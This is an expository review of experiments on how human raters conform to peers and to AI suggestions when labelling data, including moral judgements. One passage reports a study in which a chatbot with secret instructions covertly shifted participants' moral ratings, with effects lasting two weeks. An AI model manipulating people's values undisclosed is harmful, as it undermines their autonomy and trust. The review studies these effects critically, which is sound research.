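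Ho and Yin (2018) ran a similar test in *Working in Pairs* with paid workers on Mechanical Turk. They recruited 388 people to tell huskies from malamutes in photographs, 382 to read licence plates and 250 to transcribe speech. Each worker in a discussion task answered alone, then saw a partner's answer, chatted for two minutes and submitted a final answer. Workers earned 60 cents for a set of six tasks and 10 cents more for each correct answer. Every set contained both solo and discussion tasks, and sets differed only in their order, to keep people from choosing the format they preferred.

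For all three kinds of work, workers who discussed the first tasks in the set made significantly fewer errors than those who did the same tasks alone. Discussion also reduced the share of dog photographs that the majority vote got wrong, from about 20% with solo labels, however many workers voted, to about 10% with labels given after the discussion. Independent errors should cancel out in a large vote, so the 20% must be photographs that most people mislabel in the same way. Discussion can correct such an error because one worker can point out a feature that the other missed.

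The published chats also show how hard it is to tell whether a worker was persuaded or just gave in. One worker thought a dog was a malamute because of its broad snout. The partner replied that its head and ears suggested a husky, and the first worker conceded that perhaps they did. The worker may have been convinced or may only have wanted to be agreeable. In this task, at least, the new answer can be checked against the dog's correct breed to see whether it was an improvement.

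The benefit did not carry over to later tasks. Workers who had discussed the first two tasks did no better on the next two, which they completed alone. In a second experiment, on the nutritional content of food, later solo work improved only when the new tasks involved related concepts and an expert had given feedback. Ho and Yin attribute the improvement to the feedback. Discussion alone therefore probably does little to train raters for later solo work.

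Raters can also exchange reasons without talking. Ho and Yin describe a procedure by Drapeau and colleagues in which workers label an item, write an argument for their answer, read an argument for a different answer and then reconsider. A similar procedure by Chang and colleagues also collects the arguments as guidance for later workers. Both procedures made labels more accurate, and neither requires two people to be online together. This affects cost, because Ho and Yin's workers sometimes waited three minutes or more for a partner.

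Few experiments compare reasons directly with bare numbers. Gürçay and colleagues cite one from 1974, by Best, in which groups that received both statistics and reasons were more accurate than groups that received only statistics. Several differences could have contributed to the contrast between Eickhoff's ten-point loss and Ho and Yin's halved error. Ho and Yin's workers saw reasons rather than votes, but they also earned a bonus for correct answers and had committed to an answer before seeing anyone else's, so the contrast can't be attributed to reasons alone.

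### Answering privately first

The standard remedy for conformity is to have each rater record an answer before seeing anyone else's. In Deutsch and Gerard's line task, this removed most of the conformity. It is also the first step of the Delphi method, in which members of an expert panel answer anonymously, receive a summary of the group's answers and sometimes its reasons, and then revise. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999), a review of the method, found that it did better than a simple combination of independent answers in 12 studies, worse in two and equally well in two. Compared with ordinary group discussion, it did better in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two.

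These comparisons support the whole procedure but don't isolate the effect of the private first answer. Delphi panels also differ from ordinary meetings in being anonymous and having repeated rounds. Ho and Yin, and Gürçay and colleagues, compared private answers followed by discussion with no discussion at all. Isolating the effect of the private answer would require another group of workers who saw a colleague's answer before giving their own, and none of these experiments with paid workers included such a group.

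Giving a private answer first doesn't make a rater's second answer independent of other people's. Lorenz and colleagues collected a private estimate from each student before showing them anything, and the students still converged. A developer has independent labels only if it stores the first answers along with the revised ones. Comparing the two sets also shows which raters changed their answers and in which direction.

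Raters may change even their first answer if they know that others will see it. Ho and Yin's workers spent 21 seconds on a dog photograph when they expected to discuss it and 16 when they did not. In the Zurich experiment, students' first estimates varied less when they knew that the group would see them. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that some students may have avoided extreme guesses for fear of standing out. The extra time is probably welcome in a rater, but avoiding extreme answers would hide minority views from the start.

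In another of Eickhoff's tests, workers gave a provisional answer after seeing only a document's age, its length and a meaningless number. They then read the document and could change their answer. Their final answers matched the experts' 67% of the time, compared with 81% for workers who saw everything at once. When workers saw the document first and the useless details second, agreement with the experts did not fall. Committing to an answer early can make raters less likely to follow the group, but it can also make them keep a bad guess despite the evidence, so they should see the whole item before they commit.

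## Experiments on conformity in moral judgement

Researchers can't check moral judgements against a correct answer, as they can when a worker labels a dog a husky or a malamute, so experiments on moral questions measure only how far people's judgements move towards other people's, not whether they improve. Kelly and colleagues ran one of the first online experiments of this kind in 2017, according to Fedorov's *An Experimental Analysis of Moral Conformity in a Situation of Passive Social Pressure* (2024). They paid 592 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States ten cents each to judge one of two stories. In one, a family eats its dead pet dog, and in the other, the passengers of a sinking lifeboat sacrifice an overweight, injured passenger. Workers rated the act from 0 (completely acceptable) to 10 (completely condemnable).

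Some workers also read that 58 earlier participants (65 for the lifeboat) had rated the act condemnable, while others read that the same number had rated it acceptable. Both statements were true of an earlier experiment, but neither gave the total number of participants.

| Sentence about earlier participants | Mean rating, eating the dog | Mean rating, lifeboat |
|---|---|---|
| They condemned the act | 7.09 | 6.08 |
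| No sentence | 6.26 | 5.43 |
| They accepted the act | 5.80 | 4.82 |

The two sentences produced ratings about 1.3 points apart on each story, or roughly 0.4 standard deviations. If ratings followed a bell curve centred on the cut-off for calling an act wrong, this gap would mean that 58% of one group called it wrong and 42% of the other. But neither group differed significantly from the workers who read no sentence. With about 100 workers per group, the experiment was large enough to detect the gap between the two groups, but not the gap half that size between each group and the baseline. We therefore can't tell whether news of condemnation, news of acceptance, or both moved the ratings.

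In a second study with about 1,000 workers, the sentence came with a typical comment from the earlier participants, either emotional or reasoned. One emotional comment called the lifeboat passengers barbaric and their act a horrible murder. The reasoned version said that they had no right to choose who gets thrown off, and that it is never okay to take a life. Reasoned comments moved ratings towards the reported view by 1.1 points for the dog story and 0.9 for the lifeboat story, while emotional comments moved them by only 0.3 and 0.1. In the first study, the count alone had moved ratings by about 0.6 on both stories. Emotional comments may therefore have made the count less persuasive, although this compares separate groups of workers.

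Kelly and colleagues suggest that workers treated the count as evidence about a hard question, since nobody was present to approve or disapprove of them. This is plausible, but paid workers always have someone to please. The researchers admitted only workers with an approval rating of at least 80% on past tasks, who may be used to guessing what a client wants.

### Majorities for and against sacrificing one person

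Much of the research on moral conformity uses sacrificial dilemmas. In the best-known kind, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone acts in a way that kills one. People who say that killing the one is acceptable give a consequentialist answer, often called utilitarian by psychologists, which judges acts by their results. The deontological answer is that killing the one is wrong, because some acts are forbidden even when they would do more good than harm. The grandmother question is a milder version of the same conflict, because the lie would comfort her but break a rule against lying.

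Bostyn and Roets (2017), in *An Asymmetric Moral Conformity Effect*, reported that people conformed to deontological majorities but not to consequentialist ones. Before answering, participants saw what percentage of people had supposedly chosen each answer. Bostyn and Roets proposed that people who refuse to sacrifice others seem more trustworthy, so their answers carry more weight. If raters conformed in the same way, showing them each other's votes would push moral labels towards strict rules. More raters would choose Response B, which advises against lying to the grandmother, if they saw that most others had chosen it, but seeing a majority for Response A would not have the same effect.

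Fedorov doubted that the asymmetry was real. Of the 91 people in Bostyn and Roets's first sample, 75 were women, who tend to give more deontological answers than men. The second sample consisted of 392 experienced Mechanical Turk workers. All ten dilemmas came with a lopsided majority, and participants who saw ten consequentialist majorities in a row may have become suspicious.

In Fedorov's first two experiments, 202 Russian volunteers saw some dilemmas with reported majorities of 75% to 85% and neutral ones with a nearly even split. Here the asymmetry was reversed, as consequentialist majorities raised the number of consequentialist answers by about one in twelve and deontological majorities had no significant effect. One possible reason is that participants already gave mostly deontological answers, which left little room for an increase.

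To test this, Fedorov first asked a control group which answer they preferred on each of 27 dilemmas. The experimental group saw a majority for the less popular answer on 18 of them. This time people conformed in both directions, to a similar degree. Either kind of majority roughly doubled the odds that someone in the experimental group would give more answers of that kind than someone in the control group. The two groups did not differ in their answers to the nine neutral dilemmas.

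The order of questions may matter too. In *Applying the Advice Taking Paradigm to Moral Cognition Research*, Hennig and Rebholz (2022) planned to retest the original ten dilemmas with adults in the UK. They reported the results in *Applying an Advice Taking Approach to Moral Cognition Research*, the abstract of a withdrawn conference talk. The 242 people who answered only once showed the same asymmetry that Bostyn and Roets found. Among the 483 people who recorded their own judgement first, both kinds of majority influenced the final answers.

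Smaller or less direct studies don't settle whether deontological or consequentialist views have more influence. Badiev (2025), in *Personality factors of moral conformity in solving moral dilemmas under virtual group pressure*, showed students pie charts that reversed the real majorities. Some students conformed in each direction, and some moved away from the majority, but only when it was deontological. Only 66 students, including controls, took part in this stage. In a dissertation by Wolff, however, deontological advice changed people's choices in nine dilemmas and utilitarian advice had little effect, whether the advice came from a person or an AI.

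Differences between people could also create an apparent asymmetry. In *The effects of individual moral inclinations on group moral conformity*, Marton-Alper, Sobeh and Shamay-Tsoory (2022) had 363 people rate moral decisions alone and again after seeing other people's ratings. They found that participants tended to conform. In a further sample of 346, people who leaned utilitarian conformed more often, and shifted their ratings further, than people who leaned deontological. A deontological majority disagrees mainly with people who lean utilitarian, so it would change more answers even if nobody found deontologists especially trustworthy. Badiev, however, found no link between conformity and students' ethical positions.

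These experiments provide strong evidence that telling people what a majority thinks changes their moral judgements, but only weak evidence that it shifts them in a consistent direction. A developer who has shown raters earlier votes therefore can't correct the labels by assuming that the votes made everyone stricter.

### Judging in front of other people

Kundu and Cummins (2013) adapted Asch's line experiment by asking people to judge moral dilemmas either alone or among confederates. According to Bocian, Gonidis and Everett's *Moral conformity in a digital world* (2024), judgements moved towards those of the confederates for both permissible and impermissible acts. That paper also cites a 2023 study by Paruzel-Czachura, Wojciechowska and Bostyn, in which people tended to conform on sacrificial dilemmas during a video meeting. Raters who discuss items remotely are in a similar setting.

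Bocian and colleagues tested judgements of everyday behaviour instead of life-and-death choices. They asked 103 Polish students to read 20 short scenes at home and say whether the person in each was mainly good or mainly bad. In one, a woman spanks her child with a spatula for getting bad grades. In another, a woman gets a job only because her father is close friends with the boss. About two weeks later, each student judged the scenes again in a laboratory, answering after three confederates who always contradicted the student's private answer. The students switched to the confederates' answer 43% of the time.

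Some of the 43% who switched would have done so without pressure from the confederates. The experiment had no control group that answered twice without pressure, and because the confederates always opposed the first answer, every change of mind counted as conformity. Bocian and colleagues cite research in which people's moral judgements, made about a week apart, correlated at roughly 0.6 to 0.7. If a yes-or-no question splits people evenly, a correlation of that size means that 15% to 20% of answers change without any pressure, which would explain less than half of the switches.

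In the second experiment, 138 British students answered in virtual reality alongside three avatars. They switched their answers 30% of the time when told that people controlled the avatars and 26% of the time when told that an AI did, which was not a significant difference. Ordinary changes of mind could account for at least half of these switches, a larger share than in the first experiment.

Only 7 students changed their answer about one scene, while 64 did about another. Students in the first experiment conformed less on scenes in which someone caused harm (32% of the time) than on scenes about fairness, authority, loyalty or sanctity (46% to 52%). In the virtual reality experiment, conformity on harm scenes differed significantly only from conformity on authority scenes. Bocian and colleagues also cite a 2013 study by Lisciandra and others, in which people conformed less when judging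 breaches of moral norms than when judging breaches of social norms or decency. These results suggest that raters may conform less when judging whether a post is harmful than when judging whether it is inappropriate, though none of these experiments tested raters on both.

### Learning what other people do

*People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs After Receiving Descriptive Norm Information* (Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments on how people's views of an act change when they learn how common it is but not what others think of it. Mechanical Turk workers rated acts such as stealing a co-worker's lunch or cheating on a test, answered trivia questions and then rated the same acts again. The second time, they read for each act that either 20% or 80% of the people in the scene were doing it.

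All ratings used scales from 0 to 100. Workers who read 80% changed their estimate of how far most people would approve by 24 to 30 points relative to workers who read 20%. The difference was 15 to 21 points for how moral they thought other people would find the act, and only 1 to 6 points for how moral they found it themselves. When Deutchman and colleagues pooled the experiments, learning that an act was common had no significant effect on workers' own moral judgements, and learning that it was rare made those judgements very slightly harsher.

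Kelly's workers shifted their own ratings more, perhaps because they learned how other people had judged. People's judgements are better evidence about right and wrong than their behaviour, since many people may steal lunches while knowing it is wrong.

The wording of a rating task could therefore make a large difference. Raters answer "Is this post offensive to you?" with their own view, but they answer "Would most people find this post offensive?" with a guess about others, the kind of belief that changed most in these experiments. If a screen suggests that such posts are common, raters may answer the second question quite differently without changing their own views. A developer who wants to measure public opinion might even welcome the shift if the information on the screen is accurate.

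### Public compliance and private change

A rater can go along with a group without believing its answer, which psychologists call compliance. Simply Psychology, a teaching site, describes a 1958 framework by Kelman that classifies conformity by how deep the change goes and how long it lasts. Compliance is the shallowest kind, and the deepest is internalisation, in which a person adopts the group's view as their own.

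A rater who is persuaded by a colleague will probably give the same answer when working alone a week later, but one who agreed only to end an awkward discussion may not.

Whether an experiment can separate them depends mostly on when it collects answers:

| Answers collected | Examples | What they reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Once, after seeing others' views | Kelly; Bostyn and Roets | The views changed the recorded answers |
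| In private, then in front of others | Bocian and colleagues | Which people changed their answer |
| In private, in a group, then in private again | Keshmirian; Germar | Whether the change outlasted the group |

Some experiments have studied groups that discuss dilemmas and agree on a judgement. *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (Keshmirian, 2021) describes two of these, one face to face and one online. Groups of four or five people judged whether it was acceptable to break a moral rule to help the greatest number. The dilemmas included sacrificial and more realistic cases. Groups accepted breaking the rule more readily than their members had on their own. When the members later judged the dilemmas alone again, their answers were less utilitarian than the group's.

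Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami published this work in 2022, and Marginal Revolution's *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (2021) reproduces their main points. They interpret the result as normative conformity, because people consented to a judgement they did not necessarily accept. They also found that groups were less stressed than individuals after judging the dilemmas, and suggest that interaction reduces the unpleasant emotions of breaking a moral norm. Both explanations can be true, since calmer people may find it easier to consent to a view they don't hold.

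Germar's *Compromising on Moral Issues* reports two preregistered studies that contradict both main findings. As before, participants judged ten dilemmas alone, then in a group, then alone again. They rated how acceptable each option was and how strongly morality required it. Groups rated both options as more acceptable and less strongly required, as if they had settled for whatever all members could tolerate, but they did not become more utilitarian. Their judgements also moved further towards the view most members already held, and members' private judgements did change afterwards.

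A third study, *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, supports Keshmirian's utilitarian shift and uses a computational model to separate three possible causes: more concern for consequences, less concern for moral norms, and less reluctance to act. Groups differed from individuals only in having greater concern for consequences. This makes it less likely that discussion simply loosens people's morals, but it does not show whether members keep the group's view afterwards.

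The conflict between Keshmirian's and Germar's accounts matters for raters who settle disagreements by talking. If Keshmirian's account applies to them, the agreed label may be one that several of them would reject in private. If Germar's applies, discussion changes the raters' own views, and asking them again afterwards would not recover the original ones. Groups that settle for what everyone can tolerate might also call more responses acceptable than their members would alone. Developers could find out which happens by collecting private labels before and after discussion, as Keshmirian and Germar did.

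If someone's later private answer matches what they said in the group, that is good evidence that they changed their mind, but not proof. They may repeat the answer to appear consistent, especially if the researcher can connect the two. Waiting a week and making the answers anonymous would reduce this problem. A control group that answers twice without any discussion would show how many people change their minds anyway.

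### When people resist

Strong conviction seems to help some people resist a group on moral questions. Hornsey and colleagues found in 2003 that people were sometimes less likely to conform when their attitude had a strong moral basis. Bocian and colleagues report that in a 2012 experiment by Aramovich and colleagues, people with strong moral convictions against torture resisted the group more than people with weak ones. Kelly and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that small-group discussion can influence moral opinions. Both accounts can be true, because a group may persuade people with weak convictions while others resist.

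Political views predicted conformity less reliably. Bocian and colleagues expected liberals to resist conforming on questions of harm and fairness, and conservatives on questions of loyalty, authority and sanctity. Political orientation made no significant difference to conformity in their face-to-face experiment. It did make a difference in their virtual reality experiment, but the patterns only partly matched the prediction.

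Strong conviction probably protects only some labels from social influence. A rater may feel strongly about torture but have no settled view on whether a chatbot's joke about in-laws is disrespectful. If raters with strong convictions keep their answers while the rest follow whatever votes they see, a few committed raters who vote early can influence many labels, even though their views may not represent the public's.

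### How far dilemmas resemble rating items

A common criticism of sacrificial dilemmas is that people might not do what they say they would. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested this by asking participants to choose between letting five mice receive an electric shock and giving it to one mouse instead. The shock was fake, but participants did not know that. This criticism matters less for rating work, because raters also judge written material without acting on it.

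A bigger problem is that raters judge insults, health advice, jokes and refusals far more often than choices about whom to kill. A sacrificial dilemma presents two terrible options and an explicit trade-off. A rater may first have to notice that a post contains a slur or that a polite answer gives dangerous advice, and other people's votes could help the rater see what they had missed. Dilemma experiments leave out this useful kind of influence because the text already states everything that matters.

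Dilemmas are more like the contested part of a rater's work, such as the grandmother question. Fedorov's last experiment also included dilemmas about honesty and social responsibility, and the effect did not clearly depend on the type of dilemma, which makes it less likely that conformity is limited to stories about killing.

The everyday scenes used by Bocian and colleagues are the closest in content to harm and acceptability items. Kelly's experiment comes closest to the raters' setting, since its paid workers read a count on a screen. Both teams chose material on which people could reasonably be torn. Kelly and colleagues designed their stories to evoke competing intuitions, and Bocian and colleagues picked scenes that earlier participants had rated as moderately wrong. Their results therefore apply best to borderline posts and close preference pairs, and applying the 43% figure to a whole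 dataset would overstate the effect.

Working conditions also differ. Participants in these experiments judged at most a few dozen items, had no detailed guideline to follow and did not risk losing pay if they disagreed. A clear guideline might weaken the influence of other raters by giving people something else to rely on, while the threat of having their work rejected might strengthen it.

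## Experiments in which raters see a model's suggestion

A developer can show the same model suggestion to every rater who labels an item, so one wrong suggestion can influence all of them. Psychologists call excessive reliance on automated advice "automation bias". People can also rely on it too little. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, cite research in which people turned against an algorithm after seeing it err, even though it outperformed humans overall.

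### Three ways of showing a suggestion

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested model suggestions on a task that often has several defensible answers. They asked raters to mark the themes in 200 excerpts from recorded community conversations in New York about the Covid-19 pandemic. Raters could choose several of 20 labels, or none. One label, "Employers", was for speakers whose workplace had affected their health decisions. The labels require interpretation, though not moral judgment, and raters often disagreed about them even without suggestions.

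The whole project, including repeats with a second model and with conversations from Boston, involved 410 raters from the recruitment site Prolific. Five raters labelled each excerpt under each condition, and nobody took part in more than one condition. A control group saw no suggestions. The others saw labels proposed by GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, in one of three forms:

- a line of text below the excerpt, headed "Suggested tags:"
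- the same line, headed "Suggested tags from AI:"
- coloured highlighting on the proposed labels in the answer form.

The researchers then calculated what share of GPT-4's labels the raters had also chosen.

| Raters who had to choose the label | Overlap without suggestions | Overlap with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

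All five raters agreed most often with highlighting, when they all chose 38% of the proposed labels. When the suggestions came from Meta's Llama 3.1, a majority of raters chose 65% of them.

A majority vote can magnify a change in individual raters' choices. If five raters each had an independent 45% chance of choosing a label, a majority would choose it 41% of the time. If a suggestion raised each rater's chance to 70%, a majority would choose it 84% of the time. Those figures are close to the first row of the table, although the calculation ignores that some labels are more obvious than others.

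The suggestions also changed what the labels seemed to show about New Yorkers. Without suggestions, majorities of raters found only 4 excerpts in which a speaker had based a health decision on data, making this the rarest personal motive. With GPT-4's suggestions shown as plain text, majorities found 19, and the motive tied for second most common. A health department could draw different conclusions from the two sets of labels, even though human raters had approved both.

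Suggestions didn't save time. Raters took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, though some of the extra time may have gone to answering an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025) also found little reason to use suggestions for speed. Its annotators marked the kinds of situation that sentences describe. In 65% of cases, they kept only part of the machine's work and improved the rest themselves.

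Raters who saw suggestions in the New York experiment said they understood the task better and felt more confident in their answers, but they did no better on hidden test items that checked their understanding. As in Lorenz's experiment, raters' confidence was a poor guide to whether the influence was helping.

### How a model can influence its own test

Developers often test a model by comparing its labels with an answer key made from human labels. Schroeder and colleagues did this twice for GPT-4, using a key from raters who had worked without suggestions and then a key from raters who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as text. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and for a single label is

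$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{excerpts that both the model and the key give the label}}{\text{excerpts the model gives it}+\text{excerpts the key gives it}}$$

Suppose the model gives a label to ten excerpts and the key gives it to eight, with five in common. The score is 10/18, or 0.56. If raters who see the suggestions also accept three of the model's other five choices, the key has eleven excerpts, eight of them in common with the model, and the score rises to 16/21, or 0.76.

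GPT-4's average score rose from 0.47 to 0.79, and Llama's from 0.44 to 0.79, when each model was graded against a key from raters who had seen its suggestions. Each model's labels were the same in both tests, so the rise can't reflect any improvement in the models. The evaluation is circular because the model's answers influenced the key used to grade them.

The key made with suggestions could still be the more accurate one. Raters who have 20 labels to consider may overlook some, and a suggestion can remind them. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what a text reveals about its speaker, a language model identified the label "vegetarian" for the remark "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which annotators had overlooked. But the F1 score rises by the same amount whether the suggestion that raters accept is correct or mistaken.

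The model and the raters may sometimes mean different things by a label. For "Health Education & Support", GPT-4 scored 0.20 against raters who had worked without suggestions and 0.76 against those who had seen them. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have been using a different concept of the category, which raters then adopted. The same could happen with a label such as "disrespectful", and raters who had adopted the model's definition would then appear to confirm its judgement.

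Testing a different model wouldn't fully solve the problem. The agreement score between Llama's and GPT-4's labels was 0.62, well above either model's agreement with unassisted people, so test labels influenced by GPT-4 would probably inflate Llama's score too. A developer needs at least one set of test labels from raters who haven't seen any model's suggestions.

### Does higher agreement mean better labels?

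Before chatbots became common, researchers mostly saw suggestions as a way to improve labels. Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) noted in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* that earlier studies of expert annotators had found no measurable bias from suggestions, and they tested whether the same was true of beginners.

Researchers asked 21 social science students to label German tweets as unrelated to, neutral about, supportive of or critical of government measures against Covid-19. Seven students saw no suggestions. Seven saw suggestions from a small language model that the researchers had trained on 200 tweets labelled by experts. The last seven saw the same model's suggestions at first, but in the second round the researchers kept retraining it on each student's own labels. The researchers later excluded one student from this group who had accepted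 almost every suggestion in under a second.

| | No suggestions | Fixed model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between students (kappa) | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Labels that matched the experts' | 71% | 91% | 83% |

The accuracy figures are also partly circular, because they come from 60 of the 200 tweets on which the researchers had trained the model. The fixed model's suggestions were therefore right on 97% of these tweets, whereas a model trained in the same way was right on only 68% of expert-labelled tweets that it hadn't seen in training. The students became more accurate with suggestions that were nearly always right, which is weak evidence of how they would do on new tweets.

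The students did reject many suggestions. Those with the fixed model accepted 72% to 73% and didn't become less critical as they went on. They often overruled the model when a keyword had triggered its suggestion. One tweet joked that the coronavirus called for special protective measures for Naomi Campbell, who had worn a protective suit on a trip. The model labeled this a comment on government policy. A person can reject such an obvious mistake more easily than a plausible but debatable theme from GPT-4.

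Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT, why can’t anyone afford a house?*, had annotators label social media comments on a more contested subject, the housing market. The labels included how concerned each writer was and what the writer blamed for high prices. The same annotators worked without help in one round and corrected a language model's labels in the next. They agreed much more in the second round, and the mix of labels changed significantly.

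The same people labeled in both rounds, so the result can't be due to differences between groups of raters, but it could be due to practice, since the suggestions always came in the second round. However, agreement among the German students who worked without suggestions was almost the same in both rounds (0.48 and 0.47), so practice doesn't always increase agreement. Francis and colleagues also found no similar shift in the model's own labels, which makes it less likely that the comments had changed. They conclude that suggestions reduce the differences in perspective between annotators. Developers who collect moral labels may want to measure those differences.

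### Which wrong suggestions raters catch

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues used questions with known answers to test when people notice a bad suggestion. They hired 2,784 people through Prolific to check greenhouse gas figures in ten tables from company reports. Each screen showed a figure presented as an AI's suggestion and asked whether it was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves so that they could control the errors.

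They varied three things at random, which made eight groups:

- Half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. The others only had to mark it as wrong.
- Half saw three correct suggestions at the start, and half saw three wrong ones.
- Half could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 in pay, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

Everyone then checked seven more tables, with four wrong suggestions and three correct ones, and the researchers scored only these.

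Having to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion made participants reject fewer suggestions. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, compared with 66% for participants who didn't have to type a correction). Many projects that collect moral labels could reasonably ask raters to justify changing a suggested label. If only the raters who disagree have to write something, some will accept a label they would otherwise have rejected.

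The quality of the first three suggestions made no difference to later accuracy. Participants who missed the early errors would have had no reason to trust the AI less, so this doesn't show that people would ignore a poor record if they knew about it. The bonus didn't help either. It was small, most people couldn't win it, and many may already have been doing their best.

Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more. Some had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, and the sceptics among them caught more errors and were more accurate. More than half of the participants hadn't taken the survey, and their results resembled those of people who liked AI. The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain their success. The experiment also favoured sceptics because four in seven of the model's suggestions were wrong. Sceptics tended to reject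 correct suggestions too, which would have reduced their accuracy more if the model had nearly always been right.

The kind of error had the largest effect. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong part of the table, but only 31% of errors that they could recognize only by applying the written definitions. Many moral labels also depend on definitions. For example, a rater who checks whether a post is "harassment" has to apply the guideline's definition to the post.

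All the participants saw suggestions, so we can't know from this experiment how accurate they would have been without any. Some of the definitions may have been too hard for them either way. Beck and colleagues do cite a 2010 study in which errors followed a more regular pattern when annotators corrected a machine's labels than when they worked from scratch. A majority vote is less likely to remove such errors.

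### Moral advice from an AI

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people resist a machine's advice on moral questions, where many think a human should decide. The 165 participants, in Russia, answered 18 trolley-style dilemmas. A control group answered without any influence. Another group joined a video call with six confederates, who all gave the same scripted answer. The remaining two groups heard a synthetic voice that they believed was an AI. One of these groups heard only its answer, and the other also heard a sentence or two of justification, such as an appeal to minimising harm. On 12 of the dilemmas, the scripted answers went against the usual view.

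The researchers scored each participant so that a lower number meant more conformity. The average was 1.12 with the human majority, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that gave only answers. Participants conformed significantly less to the AI that gave only answers than to the other two. The difference between the human majority and the AI that gave reasons was not significant, but with about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

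The scores are also hard to interpret. The researchers say they derived the reference answers from the control group, even though the scripted answers were meant to oppose that group's views. They report no comparable score for people under no influence, so we can't tell how much the answers given without reasons influenced anyone. No group heard people give reasons, either. In Kelly's experiment, reasoned comments from other people shifted moral ratings more than emotional comments did, so the reasons may have mattered more than their coming from an AI.

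Participants said an answer aloud and then wrote one down. The two answers differed 56% of the time with the human majority, but rarely with the AI (2.6% with reasons and 0.8% without). Many people had evidently said one thing to the human group while believing another, which is normative influence. One participant who had faced the AI said in an interview, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

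Venerina and colleagues infer that people who heard the AI's reasons had truly changed their minds. They may be right, but people gave their written answers only moments after their spoken ones, and someone with no audience to please has little reason to give two different answers. The result does suggest that privacy protects raters much better from the influence of colleagues than from that of a model. Hiding a rater's answer from other people won't undo the influence of a model's reasons that the rater has already read.

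In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether such changes last. They asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of acts on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. Each participant then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below.

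| What the chatbot did | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Avoided moral questions (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Participants moved in whichever direction the chatbot pushed them, and the change lasted at least two weeks. The chatbot affected their views on punishment much less consistently.

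The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle, but some of that movement would have happened anyway, because people who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a less extreme one the next time. The average rating of the control acts stayed stable, but it started near the middle, so it doesn't rule this out. Teng and colleagues state that additional analyses excluded this explanation. An experiment that chose the direction of the chatbot's push at random would settle the matter more simply.

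The participants liked the two chatbots about equally and found them equally convincing. The researchers conclude that the participants hadn't noticed the attempt to influence them, but this evidence is indirect, since people can notice an attempt at persuasion and still like the chatbot. The researchers also suggest that a chatbot's influence may last longer than other people's, which they say usually fades within about three days. But their experiment had no human persuaders, and a discussion tailored to one person differs greatly from a glance at a group's ratings.

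A label on a screen is a much weaker influence than a chatbot instructed to persuade, so the experiment is more relevant to raters who ask a chatbot to talk through a difficult item, or who have a long conversation with a model before choosing between its responses. Those conversations could change how the raters judge similar items for weeks afterwards.

### Disclosure and answering first

Telling raters that a suggestion comes from an AI seems to do little to reduce its influence. In the New York experiment, majorities chose at least 81% of GPT-4's labels in all three forms, including the one headed "Suggested tags from AI:". Raters in the other groups may have guessed the source, which would make disclosure look less effective than it is. But Venerina's participants all believed they were hearing an AI, and its reasons still influenced them. Teng and colleagues cite a study in which biased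 AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes on social issues even when the researchers warned them about the bias.

Asking raters to answer before they see any sign of the model's view looks more promising. *MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used this order to collect moral ratings from Mechanical Turk workers. The workers saw an image and rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable various actions would be in that setting, such as accepting an opened bottle of water from an older stranger after feeling overheated. A model rated the same actions, and if its rating differed from the worker's by at least one point, the software asked the worker to confirm their rating.

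The software made this request for 5,284 of the 21,977 scenarios, and workers changed their rating in 366 of those cases (6.9%). That percentage covers only cases in which the worker and the model had disagreed, so it is not directly comparable to the 81–87% in the New York experiment, which includes labels that raters would have chosen anyway.

Even so, the order of events probably explains much of the difference. Raters who see a suggestion first can accept it without forming a view of their own. The workers in *MM-SCALE* already had a view, and changing it meant making the effort to reconsider and admitting a mistake. A request to confirm an answer may also be less persuasive than a specific alternative, and a five-point moral rating is a different task from choosing among 20 themes.

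Park and colleagues didn't set out to measure this influence. They had no group that saw the model's rating first, and they didn't ask workers to reconfirm a random selection of answers, so we don't know how many of the 366 changes were ordinary second thoughts. A low rate of change isn't always good either, because some workers, like Eickhoff's, may have stuck to a poor first answer.

*WhoSaidIt* follows the same order for a different kind of label. Its annotators record a judgement before they see the model's output, and an expert later reviews the items where they and the model disagree. The developer keeps the independent labels and can still use the model to find what the annotators missed.

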